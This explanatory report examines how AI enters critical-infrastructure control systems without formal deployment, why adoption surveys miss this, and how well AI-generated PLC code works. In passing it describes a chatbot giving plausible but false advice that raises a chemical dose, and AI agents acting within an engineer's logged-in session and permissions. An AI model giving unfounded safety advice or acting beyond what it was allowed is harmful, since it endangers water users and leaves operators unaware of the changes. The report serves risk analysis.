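# Indirect routes by which AI reaches critical infrastructure without formal deployment

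## Control systems and the four indirect routes

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power grids, water works and hospitals, whose failure would quickly harm many people. Much of it runs on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes, as distinct from office IT. The organisation in charge can formally deploy AI in such a system by buying or building it, approving it and documenting it. AI can also enter without such a decision, by four indirect routes. An engineer may paste AI-written code into a controller, a shift operator may ask a chatbot what an alarm means, a forecast made with AI may change a pumping schedule, or a supplier may ship a device with a trained model inside.

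An indirect route is a way for AI output or an AI model to affect an infrastructure process without the operator formally deploying it. Attackers' use of AI against infrastructure is not an indirect route, because it does not come through the operator's own work or purchases. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes one such attempt, on a Mexican water utility.

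Drinking water is a good example because the sector is so scattered. In Federal News Network's *Our drinking water systems are more connected than ever* (2026), Dave Hinchman of the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, put the number of US owner-operators at 170,000. He added that federal agencies have little power to compel them and mostly have to persuade them. What a plant writes down about AI therefore probably depends on local decisions.

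### How a water plant runs

A fictional plant draws river water, filters and disinfects it, and pumps it to a town. One of the plant's small jobs, keeping the treated water at a pH of 7.8 by adding sodium hydroxide (lye), is the example for most of what follows.

A sensor in the outlet pipe measures the pH. A programmable logic controller (PLC) compares the measurement with the target, which engineers call the set point, and adjusts the speed of the dosing pump. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this arrangement of sensor, controller and actuator as a control loop in its 2023 guide to OT security. A PLC is an industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs a control program and sets outputs such as valves and motors. Each cycle is called a scan and typically takes tens of milliseconds.

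The heart of the program can be very short. Here is a simplified version in Structured Text, a textual PLC programming language defined in the standard IEC 61131-3:

`PumpSpeed := 40.0 + 20.0 * (SetPoint - MeasuredPH);`

With a set point of 7.8 and a measured pH of 7.5, the pump runs at 40 + 20 × 0.3 = 46 per cent of full speed. If the pH rises to 8.0, the speed falls to 36 per cent. A real program would also adjust for water flow and cap the result at 100. Nothing in the line checks whether the set point or the measurement makes sense.

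Control-room staff watch the loop and can change its set point on screens known as human-machine interfaces (HMIs). The screens belong to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers readings from many PLCs, raises alarms and sends commands back to the PLCs. A database called the historian stores the readings. Engineers write PLC programs on a workstation in their office and download them to the controller. Suppliers are further removed from the loop. They include the firm that made the PLC, the integrator that programmed it and the manufacturer that sends firmware updates for the pH analyser.

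An event in Oldsmar, Florida, in February 2021 shows how much a single setting can do. According to *Remote Access Attack on Oldsmar Water Treatment Facility 2021* (2025), from CyOTE, a US programme on OT security, an intruder used the SCADA workstation and HMI at a water plant serving 15,000 customers to change the sodium hydroxide concentration. Later accounts dispute that there was an intruder, but whoever made the change needed no new code. According to the *Notice to Public Water Suppliers* that relayed the FBI's joint report on the event, staff noticed the new dose immediately and corrected it before the SCADA software raised an alarm.

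Some plants also have a separate safety instrumented system, which brings a process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, so a fault in the ordinary controls does not necessarily disable it, although some modern versions exchange data with the control system. NIST describes these systems as typical of chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, so a small water works may not have one. The fictional plant has only a high-pH cut-off, which is a few lines in the same PLC program that runs the pump.

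### Where the routes enter

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which has levels from 0 (the physical process) to 5 (the corporate network). CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partner agencies in six other countries, uses the model to show where AI tends to be used. The last column of the table below adds the indirect routes.

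| Purdue level | What it holds | In the example plant | Indirect route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | pH sensor, dosing pump | Embedded model inside an instrument |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Dosing PLC | AI-written code; embedded model in the controller |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, HMIs | Control-room screens | Chatbot advice, once an operator acts on it |
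| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians, site-wide operational support | Historian, maintenance and pumping schedules | AI-generated analysis; embedded model in a supplier's software |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Forecasts, reports, purchasing | Origin of much of the code and analysis used below |

CISA puts predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at levels 4 and 5, potentially working on data exported from the plant. This describes reasonably well where the software runs, but it is a poor guide to where its effects occur. An engineer can use a language model on an office laptop to write code that a PLC at level 1 runs the same afternoon, and a shift operator's private phone is not on the plant's network at all.

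Much of OT security works by controlling traffic between levels. Plants put firewalls or one-way gateways between them, and CISA recommends pushing data out of the OT network without giving AI systems standing access into it. These measures can block a network connection, but they can't stop a person from reading a number on one screen and typing it into another.

### Formal deployment, and four ways around it

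Formal deployment is the use of an AI system that the operating organisation has both approved and recorded as AI. Charlotte Water drew up an AI framework with its employees, according to Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, and this kind of process can meet both conditions. Trade press writers also tend to assume, as in Water Online's *AI Governance Policy Starter Template For Water And Wastewater Utilities*, that utilities need a governance baseline before adopting AI. With the indirect routes, there may be no moment of adoption for the baseline to precede.

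Suppose the fictional utility keeps an AI inventory, a list of every AI system it uses, and the list is empty even though nobody has lied. The following cases are also fictional. CISA warns of several of the mechanisms behind them but reports no actual incident by any of the four routes.

The pH reading is noisy, so the pump keeps speeding up and slowing down. An engineer asks a chatbot for a Structured Text routine that averages the last 600 readings, one per second, and pastes it into the PLC program. It works well until the next restart. The routine keeps its readings in a list that starts out full of zeros, so the average then begins near zero and takes ten minutes to catch up. At a pH near zero, the formula above gives almost 200 per cent of full speed, so the pump runs at full speed for about the first five minutes. The high-pH cut-off doesn't stop it, because it uses the same averaged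 value. Independence in a safety instrumented system is meant to prevent this sort of failure. An auditor would find only a few dozen lines of ordinary code.

A chatbot can affect the plant through advice alone. One night the low-pH alarm sounds, with the reading at 7.0. The operator describes it to a general chatbot on a private phone, and the chatbot recommends raising the set point by one unit until the alarm clears. But the sensor is dirty and reads low, so the water is already getting too much lye. Raising the set point from 7.8 to 8.8 takes the pump from 56 to 76 per cent. CISA warns that AI can fabricate plausible but false answers, and concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Staff at Oldsmar caught a change they had not expected, but here the operator made the change and expects the dose to rise. The SCADA log shows the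 new set point and the operator's name, but not the chatbot's advice.

AI-generated analysis can reach a water utility through, for example, a consultant who sends it a demand forecast every week. The consultant has begun to produce the forecast with a language model and exported historian data, but does not mention this because nobody asked. The utility has the forecast on file as a PDF with the consultant's logo on it. If one forecast is a fifth too low, a supervisor might rely on it and take a filter out of service for maintenance during what turns out to be a heatwave, leaving the town's reservoir running down by evening.

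An embedded model is a trained AI model shipped inside a supplier's device, firmware or software, so it arrives through purchasing. In a fictional example, a water utility replaces a worn-out pH analyser with a newer version, whose firmware uses a small trained model to tell real readings from sensor noise. The order form lists the analyser but doesn't mention the model. If the model classes a reading as noise, the analyser repeats the last good value. After a storm, the river changes faster than anything in the training data, so the model rejects true readings and the programmable logic controller (PLC) sets the chemical dose from an outdated value. According to CISA, some operational technology (OT) devices now come with built-in AI, and some modern PLCs run lightweight pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies.

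Like this inventory, a review of a whole sector can show no AI. For *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) reviewed government reports and research literature before a June 2024 workshop and found no current or near-term examples of AI in water-sector OT or IT. They acknowledged that the material from the US Environmental Protection Agency was dated, and that nobody knew how many organisations in the financial, energy and water sectors were using AI, or for what. They also noted that infrastructure providers have long relied on commercial IT security products that contain AI, and that workshop participants worried about employees putting sensitive information into outside language models. The lack of examples is just as compatible with a water sector full of cases like the four above as with one that had no AI in 2024.

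### Forbidden, unlogged and unknown use

Unrecorded use is AI use that appears in none of the operator's inventories or survey answers. People often call it "shadow AI", but that term covers less. ITPro's *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT* defines shadow AI as the use of tools that security teams have not expressly authorised. The acting head of CISA uploaded contracting documents to ChatGPT while the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, was blocking the tool for other employees. His case fits the definition awkwardly because the agency says he had permission.

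It helps to distinguish three situations. Sometimes somebody uses AI despite the utility's rule against it. Sometimes the utility allows the use, and may even pay for the subscription, but never logs which work it went into. And sometimes the utility does not know AI is being used, because a supplier, contractor or consultant made the choice.

The averaging routine could belong to any of the four routes. If the utility bans chatbots, using one to write the routine is forbidden. If it gives every engineer an AI assistant and keeps no record of what they do with it, the use is allowed but unlogged. If an outside integrator wrote the routine with a chatbot and delivered it as normal work, no one at the utility knows. The code and the risk to the water are the same in each case, but the chance of finding out differs a lot. An engineer who broke a rule has a reason to keep quiet, while one with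 a company licence would probably tell anyone who asked. In the integrator's case, the utility would answer "no" to an adoption survey in good faith.

The routes can overlap inside one organisation. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an automation professional body, warns that low-code and no-code platforms let almost anyone create a model and that shadow AI can then spread silently from team to team. One technician may build a model against the rules, and a colleague who inherits it a year later may take it for an ordinary working spreadsheet.

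### Running models and leftover output

The routes also differ in what they leave in the system. An embedded model stays there and keeps running. The output of the analyser's classifier depends on river conditions, and the supplier can alter the classifier with a firmware update. CISA lists drift among the risks, meaning that a model loses accuracy as conditions move away from its training data. However, the utility can find an embedded model by asking the supplier whether the device contains one. It can then enter the model in the inventory, monitor it, and negotiate for a way to switch the feature off.

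With code, advice and reports, only the AI's output remains. Once the averaging routine is in the PLC, the pump no longer depends on the chatbot that wrote it. The routine is fixed text and does not drift, so an engineer can read it, simulate a restart and find the zeros, provided that the plant's management of change (its procedure for reviewing, approving, testing and logging changes) calls for such a test. But nobody can reliably tell from the code where it came from. CISA recommends that operators inventory AI components and log their inputs and outputs, which is sound for the analyser, but the PLC contains no AI component to list or log. Advice leaves the least evidence, only a changed number in the plant and a conversation on somebody's phone.

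AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out actions by themselves, don't fall clearly on either side of this line. Cyolo's *AI Agents in OT* (2026) points out that an AI tool on an authorised engineer's laptop may be able to act within the engineer's logged-in session and permissions, even if the organisation has never formally deployed AI in its control systems. Cyolo sells access controls, so it benefits from this concern, and it presents the danger only as a possibility, but the mechanism is plausible. A running model could change the plant's settings during such a session. After the engineer closes the laptop, the model no longer has access, but the changed settings remain under the engineer's name.

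## What AI adoption surveys count and what they leave out

Governments, vendors and journalists mostly measure the spread of AI with adoption counts, which give the number or share of organisations that say they use it. Three recent counts relevant to critical infrastructure appear to conflict. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that 19.8 per cent of US businesses reported using AI in the survey period ending 3 May 2026. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report*, a survey of more than 1,000 decision-makers at industrial firms, puts adoption at 61 per cent, while 20 per cent call their deployment mature. In the *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* by Takepoint Research, an industrial cybersecurity analyst firm, 87.7 per cent of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI, but only 7.9 per cent had deployed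 it for several functions. Nozomi Networks, one of the survey's sponsors, announced these results in a press release, *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What the question covers | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Representative sample of US employers | AI in any business function, last two weeks | 19.8% | US government |
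| Cisco | Decision-makers at firms with revenues over $100 million, 19 countries | Stage of AI adoption in industrial operations | 61% broad or mature; 20% mature | Cisco |
| Takepoint | Volunteers on a public web form | AI in the OT cybersecurity programme | 87.7% using to planning; 7.9% in several functions | Nozomi Networks, BlastWave and Industrial Cyber |

Most of the spread comes from the middle columns and has little to do with how much AI is in any plant.

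### Who answers

The Census Bureau surveys businesses of every size. Dror Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same data up to August 2026, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest reported using AI. Most American businesses are tiny, so the national figure is close to theirs. Cisco left out firms with revenues below $100 million, and 65 per cent of its respondents worked for firms above $1 billion. The Census figure of 37 per cent for businesses with at least 250 employees is therefore a fairer comparison with Cisco's. Using it closes about two-fifths of the gap between the surveys, without accounting for differences in wording.

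Neither survey covers waterworks well. A town that runs its own water supply is not a business, so it presumably falls outside the Census sample. In Cisco's sample, a fifth of respondents came from electronics and semiconductors and 1 per cent from water and wastewater. Cisco also published a separate edition, the *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities*, in which 62 per cent of utilities were deploying AI "at scale" and 17 per cent called their deployment mature. This edition draws on just over 175 people, of whom half worked in renewable energy and 3 per cent, or about five people, worked in water.

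A respondent's job also affects what a survey can count. IT-Online's *Industrial AI moves into physical operations* (2026) describes Cisco's respondents as OT decision-makers, but by Cisco's own breakdown 44 per cent worked in IT, 17 per cent in executive leadership and 3 per cent in a department called OT. The people who work near the machines, counting OT, operations, engineering and automation together, made up roughly a quarter. An IT director can say which AI platforms the firm has bought, but is not well placed to know whether an engineer has pasted AI-generated code into a controller.

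Takepoint recruited through a public web form that anyone could fill in anonymously, and offered early access to the results and an online event in return. People who already care about AI in OT security are more likely to spend five minutes on such a form, so 87.7 per cent is probably too high an estimate for the industry. Nozomi's release gives no sample size. Its percentages fit a sample of 302, in which case 7.9 per cent would be 24 people, but they also fit some larger samples. A conventional margin of error would not help much, because it assumes a random sample.

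All the private sponsors have something to sell. Cisco makes industrial networking equipment, and its report concludes that AI at scale needs better industrial networks. Nozomi and BlastWave sell OT security. These commercial interests probably shaped which questions the sponsors paid for, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

### What the questions cover

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any business function". *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, published by the business finance software company Ramp, reports that the share of firms saying yes nearly doubled, to 18 per cent. It argues that the old question was vague and missed AI in back-office work such as finance and customer service. AI use was already rising before the change, but Poleg warns against reading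 the jump as pure growth. Few firms can have changed what they did in the weeks between the two versions.

Cisco asked respondents to choose the option that best described their "current stage of AI adoption in industrial operations". Its chart has four answers: exploring or piloting (14 per cent), early deployment in select areas (25), broad deployment across multiple sites (41) and mature, scaled deployment (20). These add up to 100, and none of them is "we don't use AI". Cisco may have screened out firms without AI before this question, in which case the 61 per cent reporting broad or mature deployment is a share of adopters only. Or such firms may have had to choose one of the four answers and picked "exploring". Either way, the figure can't show what proportion of industrial firms have adopted AI.

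The 61 per cent is the sum of the last two answers. Cisco describes these firms as using AI "at scale", while IT-Online describes them as using it in live industrial operations. IT-Online's description should also cover firms with an early deployment in select areas, which would raise the figure to 86 per cent. A strict reading of "at scale" would cover only the 20 per cent with a mature deployment. The same answers can therefore support figures from 20 to 86 per cent.

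Takepoint's questions on current use cover only AI that defends OT against attack. It first asks about the organisation's use of AI "within your OT cybersecurity program", which includes a model that watches network traffic for intruders but not one that sets the lye dose. Nozomi reports in its headline that fewer than 8 per cent of OT companies have "robust AI deployment", which presents a finding about security functions as one about AI in general. A water company could use machine learning to run half its pumps and still not be counted in the 7.9 per cent.

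The surveys disagree even on this narrow subject. In Takepoint's results, 33.8 per cent used AI for threat detection and alerting. Trend's *Honeywell: 99% expect AI to shape OT cybersecurity in next 2-3 years* reports that Honeywell, another seller of OT security, found 72 per cent for AI-enabled threat detection. The gap is smaller for incident response. Takepoint's figure, which included triage, was 22.2 per cent. Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report* describes a survey of 600 UK infrastructure security professionals for the security firm Bridewell, in which 36 per cent used AI to automate incident response. It is hard to trust any of these estimates as a measure of the whole industry when they can differ by a factor of two for roughly the same function.

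In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, 37 per cent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks surveyed more than 1,600 security and operations leaders and found that 19 per cent used AI in four or more operational areas. A firm using AI in three areas, including process control, would count towards the SANS figure but not the Palo Alto one.

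Survey answers also depend on what respondents count as AI. CISA distinguishes machine learning from traditional statistical modelling, in which people use mathematical formulas to describe relationships between variables, but notes that both are used to predict outcomes from data. A utility that has forecast demand with a regression since the 1990s could therefore reasonably say either that it uses AI or that it doesn't. It may change its answer if its supplier relabels the same forecast as AI in the next release, even though the software works as before.

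### What a truthful manager would answer

Suppose the manager of the fictional water plant receives all three questionnaires and answers each honestly. The plant has the averaging routine in its PLC, the operator who uses a chatbot on a private phone, the consultant's forecast and the new pH analyser.

The averaging routine would probably not appear in any of these surveys. Under the current Census wording, an engineer's use of a chatbot to write code for the plant counts as AI in a business function, so the correct answer would be yes. But the question covers only the last two weeks, so a month later the correct answer would be no, even though the code would still be averaging pH readings and may run for ten years. Cisco's question is about a stage of adoption, and few people would describe forty lines of Structured Text as one. Takepoint's questions on current use don't apply, because the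 routine has nothing to do with security.

If an outside integrator wrote the routine, the Census Bureau might still count the AI use, but as the integrator's. The integrator would truthfully report using AI, and the survey would record one engineering firm's adoption, with no link to the plants where its code runs. To recognize the AI use, the plant's manager would need to know how the supplier works, and may have no way of finding out. Idaho National Laboratory's *GRAINS Workshop 2026 Guiding Questions* (2026) raises for discussion, but does not answer, the question of how a buyer would know that AI had designed a driver, a small program that lets software communicate with hardware.

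It's debatable whether a business "uses AI" when one operator consults a chatbot through a private account. A manager who hasn't been told about this use can't report it in a survey. Surveys that ask employees directly come closer to capturing it. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* mentions well-meaning staff who try ChatGPT and similar tools on control-system performance and maintenance, but gives no figure for how many do.

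The utility buys its demand forecast from a consultant who uses AI to make it. The manager, who has only a PDF and an invoice, doesn't know this and answers no to the Census question. A manager who did know might answer yes, although the question's wording doesn't make clear whether using someone else's AI output counts.

The pH analyser is the only one of the four with a model running inside the plant. The truthful answer to both the Census and Cisco questions is arguably yes for as long as the device is on. But the order form does not mention the model, and a two-week business survey is unlikely to prompt anyone to ask the manufacturer.

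Managers may not know what even the AI they have deliberately installed can do. Among the operational AI deployments in the SANS survey, 26 per cent could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents were unsure whether another 26 per cent could. According to SANS, as reported by Help Net Security, such a system typically combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and no provider documents what the combined system can do. Managers are unlikely to know more about a contractor's chatbot than about these formal deployments.

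Takepoint did ask about physical effects, such as whether organisations had a protocol for keeping a human involved in AI-driven decisions that could affect physical processes. The question closest to the indirect routes was whether they had mapped which AI-driven decisions in their OT environment could directly influence physical processes, safety systems or operational continuity, and 11.9 per cent had formally mapped and reviewed them. Some of the other 88 per cent presumably have no such decisions to map. Those that did the mapping could only include decisions they knew about. A careful utility could list its one approved forecasting tool and still leave out everything in the four cases above.

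None of the twelve questions in Takepoint's survey specifically covers employees' own tools or AI inside vendors' products. Industrial Cyber, the publisher behind the survey, knew about this gap. In its *SME Questionnaire Form*, a call for expert comment, the editors wrote that AI had already entered OT security through vendor products, cloud services and employees' use of general-purpose tools, and asked where organisations were most likely to overlook it. The form is an editorial brief and reports no findings.

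### How the same counts overstate

Adoption counts also overstate some firms' reliance on AI, because they count minor uses the same as major ones. According to the Census Bureau, its old wording was about producing goods or services rather than simple tasks like drafting emails. The new wording includes those tasks. If the fictional utility's press officer polishes a newsletter with a chatbot, the utility counts as using AI in a business function, just like a firm that lets a model run its filters. The Bureau has added an experimental supplement that breaks use down into 15 business functions, including finance, marketing and information technology. This should help separate minor uses from the rest, although the headline figure still combines them.

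Takepoint's 87.7 per cent includes both organisations that plan to look at an AI product next year and those that rely on one today. The results for AI agents show how quickly such a figure shrinks under a stricter definition. Nearly half of Takepoint's respondents had formally evaluated, piloted or deployed agentic AI for some security function, about 21 per cent had at least reached a pilot, and 5.0 per cent had it in production.

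Even if overcounting and undercounting roughly cancel out in a survey's total, the survey can still misidentify which utilities have AI that can affect their operations. In a hypothetical group of 100 water utilities, 20 tell a survey that they use AI. In 14 of these, the AI is used only in the office, and in the other 6 it can affect the water. Among the 80 that say no, 12 have AI-written code or an embedded model that can affect the water without anyone in charge knowing it is there. The survey's figure of 20 is close to the true figure of 18, but only 6 of those 18 utilities said yes, so an inspector who visited only the utilities that said yes would miss the other 12.

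### Does AI spread slowly where safety is at stake?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a general reason to expect little AI in places like control rooms. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from their spread through the economy, which they argue depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions can change. They expect this spread to be even slower in safety-critical work. Part of their evidence is a set of about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them, for instance in criminal justice. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression.

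They think safety is a major reason for the lag. The more complex a model is, the harder it is for testers to anticipate every condition it will meet. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, which supplies hospital records software. The tool did well in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for it. Regulation slows adoption further, through bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical devices, and laws such as the EU's AI Act.

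The surveys neither confirm nor refute this. The figure of 5.0 per cent with agentic AI in production is consistent with a slow spread, but it concerns security work. Cisco's chart has no category for firms without AI, so its 61 per cent is not a real counterexample. The 50 applications are about decisions on individual people, so applying the pattern to pumps and valves requires a further assumption, though a reasonable one.

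A more serious objection is that slow formal adoption is not evidence of slow indirect use. The constraints that Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly apply when an organisation decides whether to put an AI system into service. Someone has to validate it, a regulator may have to clear it, and a manager has to approve it. On indirect routes, nobody makes that decision about the AI. Strict rules could even increase indirect use, because an engineer who would wait a year for an approved tool can open a chatbot in a few seconds. The sepsis tool was not an indirect route as defined here, because hospitals knew what it was and chose to use it, but the model and its faults still reached them through a software supplier they already had.

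The essay comes closest to a reply when it distinguishes how many people use AI from how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study in which 40 per cent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but note that this amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours because most people used it rarely. They could add that some checks on adoption apply whether or not anyone labels the technology as AI. For example, a plant that tests every change to its control code also tests the changes written by AI.

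The second point is strong for plants that test every change. The first works well for productivity, which the hours were meant to indicate, but less well for exposure, the extent to which an AI error could change a critical process. The engineer at the fictional plant spent perhaps ten minutes with the chatbot, which is close to nothing in a count of work hours, but the routine has been in the dosing loop ever since.

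## AI-written code in control software

Generated code must pass through an engineering tool, the program engineers use to write PLC code, check it and send it to the controller. Two widely used tools are Siemens' TIA Portal and CODESYS. Suppose an engineer at the fictional water plant wants the lye pump to start only after a valve on the lye line has opened. She types this requirement into a general chatbot, which returns Structured Text. She pastes the code into the engineering tool and links each name in it to a physical terminal, so that `OpenValve` drives the real valve. The tool compiles the program, translating it into instructions for the controller. She then downloads it to the PLC, which runs it on every scan.

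The compiler catches some mistakes in generated code, such as an undeclared name or an attempt to add a number to text. But it cannot check the code against the physical equipment. If the code opens a valve, waits five seconds and starts a pump, it compiles without a warning even if the valve needs eight seconds to open.

Until fairly recently, much of the control code written by general models did not compile. Each vendor extends the standard language, Structured Text, in its own way, and Siemens calls its version Structured Control Language (SCL). Yang, Wu and colleagues report in *AutoPLC* that good public Structured Text is scarce, so models have had little to learn from and tend to slip into the constructs of similar languages such as Pascal. In their experiments, code from Claude 3.5, then an advanced general model, compiled in 27 per cent of cases in TIA Portal and 58 per cent in CODESYS.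 More than 90 per cent of the code compiled when they used their own system, which looks up the vendor's functions and returns compiler errors to the model for correction.

Those compiler errors were a nuisance, but they forced somebody to read the code before it could run. A system that repairs them automatically removes that accidental safeguard and leaves the five-second wait unchanged. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) evaluates generated programs scan by scan instead of relying on compilation.

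### Plant engineers, contractors and suppliers

The evidence that plant engineers use general chatbots in this way is mostly anecdotal. Siemens Xcelerator Community's *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026), a post promoting Siemens' own assistant, opens by addressing readers who have pasted PLC code into a generic AI tool and then spent half an hour fixing the result. The post gives no count, but this opening suggests that more than a few of its readers have done so. Plant engineers have an advantage over others who might use AI to write the plant's code because they know the equipment. They may remember, for example, that a valve sticks in winter, and they will probably be on site when the new program first runs.

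Contractors and integrators write code for many plants and usually know each one less well than its own staff do. Siemens' *How generative AI transforms automation engineering* describes a pilot at Prism Systems, an integrator that works for warehouses, car plants, food factories and paper mills. Prism's engineers prompted Siemens' assistant to write reusable blocks of PLC code. Siemens says they got a complete, documented block into a TIA Portal project faster than they could have by hand, but gives no times. Prism's vice-president of engineering expects AI to write a growing share of the common control blocks, with developers still responsible for the prompts and the overall design.

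An integrator that installs the same block at thirty sites has thirty chances to discover a fault in it, but until someone does, all thirty sites share that fault. This is a common-cause fault, one that affects many sites because they share a supplier, component or model.

A supplier's own developers may also use AI, for instance to write the firmware of a pH analyser or the library of ready-made functions that comes with a PLC. The product then contains ordinary code written with AI, not a trained model. Plants generally get firmware only in compiled form, so the engineer who could read thirty lines of Structured Text can't read it and has to rely on the supplier's testing. A firmware update can also bring AI-written code into the dosing loop without any change to the plant's own PLC program.

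### Assistants inside the engineering tools

Automation vendors have started to build chatbots into their engineering tools. According to Engineering News' *Smart evolution* (2025), users of Beckhoff's TwinCAT CoAgent can ask it in a chat window to write PLC or operator-screen code, or to explain and review existing logic. Schneider Electric's copilot in EcoStruxure Automation Expert generates, explains and tests PLC code. Siemens' Eigen Engineering Agent works directly in TIA Portal, and Siemens' *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026) lists PLC code and operator screens among its outputs. Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) reports that more than 100 customers in 19 countries piloted the agent before its general release on 20 April 2026.

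The vendors argue that their assistants are safer than general models because they have more information to work from. Schneider Electric says that early generic tools produced boilerplate "unusable in real industrial environments". Its own copilot draws on validated code libraries, hardware constraints and knowledge of the customer's application, and Schneider wants human experts to review the output. The design is sensible, and the compile rates for Claude 3.5 suggest that the problem it addresses is real. But Schneider is selling the copilot, and when it claims that the tool cuts development time by up to 30 to 50 per cent, it describes no measurement behind the figure and publishes no error rates.

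*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) presents a copilot from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA that stores information about the specific plant, so the engineer doesn't have to explain the plant again with each request. The copilot's access to tools widens in stages, from plain chat up to deployment, and the engineer controls every step that has real-world effects.

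A utility's AI inventory can easily miss an assistant like the Eigen agent. If the inventory lists only TIA Portal, which the utility may have used for fifteen years, it won't show that the utility has an AI assistant. Even an entry for the agent would cover only the tool, not the code it wrote.

Built-in assistants also change how closely engineers handle the code. An engineer who copies thirty lines from a browser has at least seen them. Siemens stresses that its agent carries out all its actions inside TIA Portal, and describes the change for its customers as one from "manually executing tasks to orchestrating outcomes". Engineers who work this way may well read less Structured Text. But an assistant inside the engineering tool could mark every block it writes and keep the prompt, which a chatbot on a private phone can't do for the plant. Buyers would benefit from asking for these features.

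### How much control code AI has written

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many PLC programs contain AI-written code or how many PLC programmers use AI. The closest evidence concerns embedded software, the code inside devices such as medical equipment, vehicles and industrial controllers. RunSafe Security, a security vendor, surveyed more than 200 people in the US, the UK and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports that more than 80 per cent of respondents use AI in development and 83 per cent have put AI-generated code into production systems.

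This is fairly direct evidence about the supplier's developers. However, the 83 per cent includes people who have deployed such code only "in limited cases", which could mean a single AI-written function in a diagnostic menu. Nearly half reported using AI-generated code across multiple systems, which is a stricter test. The sample is also small, and the sponsor sells security. Still, if the practice were rare, the sample would have to be very distorted to produce a figure of 83 per cent. A water utility that has recently bought new instruments should probably assume that AI wrote some of the code in them.

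The figure is a much weaker guide to the programs that plant engineers and integrators write. Embedded developers often work in C or C++, and models have had vast amounts of public code in those languages to learn from. PLC programmers work in vendor dialects with few public examples, and many of them draw their programs as diagrams, which current models handle less well. *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models*, a conference paper from June 2026 that was not peer reviewed, compared Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Grok V3 on Structured Text and on function block diagrams, a graphical PLC language. The models could write working programs for a wide range of control tasks, particularly in Structured Text, but made more errors with the diagrams, where they had to keep many references and connections consistent.

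RunSafe asked whether people had deployed any AI-generated code, but a plant's exposure depends on all the code it runs, much of which may be older than ChatGPT. Schneider Electric says that at many machine builders, up to 80 per cent of a machine's application stays the same from one project to the next. At that level of reuse, an engineer who used AI for all the new code would still deliver a program that is mostly old.

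AI has probably written only a small part of the PLC code now in service, though a much larger share of PLC programmers have at least tried using it. As the built-in assistants spread, this use will probably increase the share of code in service that AI has written. These are guesses, and the Eigen agent's 100 pilot customers are weak evidence for them, since a pilot customer may have generated a test block and never downloaded it to a working machine.

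### How PLCWorld tests generated programs

There is better evidence on how often such code is wrong. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) connected generated PLC programs to simulated machines and observed what the machines did. After each scan, the simulator moves the grippers, lifts and conveyors according to the program's outputs, and their new positions determine the sensor readings for the next scan. A program's mistakes therefore affect the readings it receives later. The five earlier studies of AI-written PLC code that *PLCWorld* reviewed mostly checked whether programs compiled or met stated properties, and none reported safety violations in a plant.

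PLCWorld has 100 tasks, half on motion control (moving devices to the right place) and half on material handling (picking up, carrying and handing over workpieces). The researchers invented the tasks but took the underlying control problems from 2,201 industrial project files and documents. Easy tasks require coordination only within one basic function, such as closing a gripper. Medium tasks involve several functions of one job. Hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment, such as assembly, inspection and rework stations around one rotating table.

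Each task has several operating conditions, which vary factors such as the starting position or how quickly a device responds, within limits stated in the task description. There are 473 task-condition pairs in total. The researchers asked each of six models for three programs per task and ran each program under all of its task's conditions, which gave 1,419 cases per model.

They then applied three measures. *Task Success* means that the simulated plant reaches the required state by the deadline, with all the required events in the right order, and stays there for as long as the task demands. A program gets no credit for only reporting that it has finished. *Safety Violation* means that the program breaks any of the task's safety constraints at any point, for example by giving two conflicting commands or moving a device when it must not move. The violation counts even if the plant recovers.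 A program can therefore achieve Task Success and still commit a Safety Violation.

*Execution Gap* is about what a superficial check misses. Before the simulation, PLCWorld checks whether each program has the required structure and uses the inputs and outputs correctly. The gap is then:

`Execution Gap = accepted cases with a task failure, a violation or both / all accepted cases`

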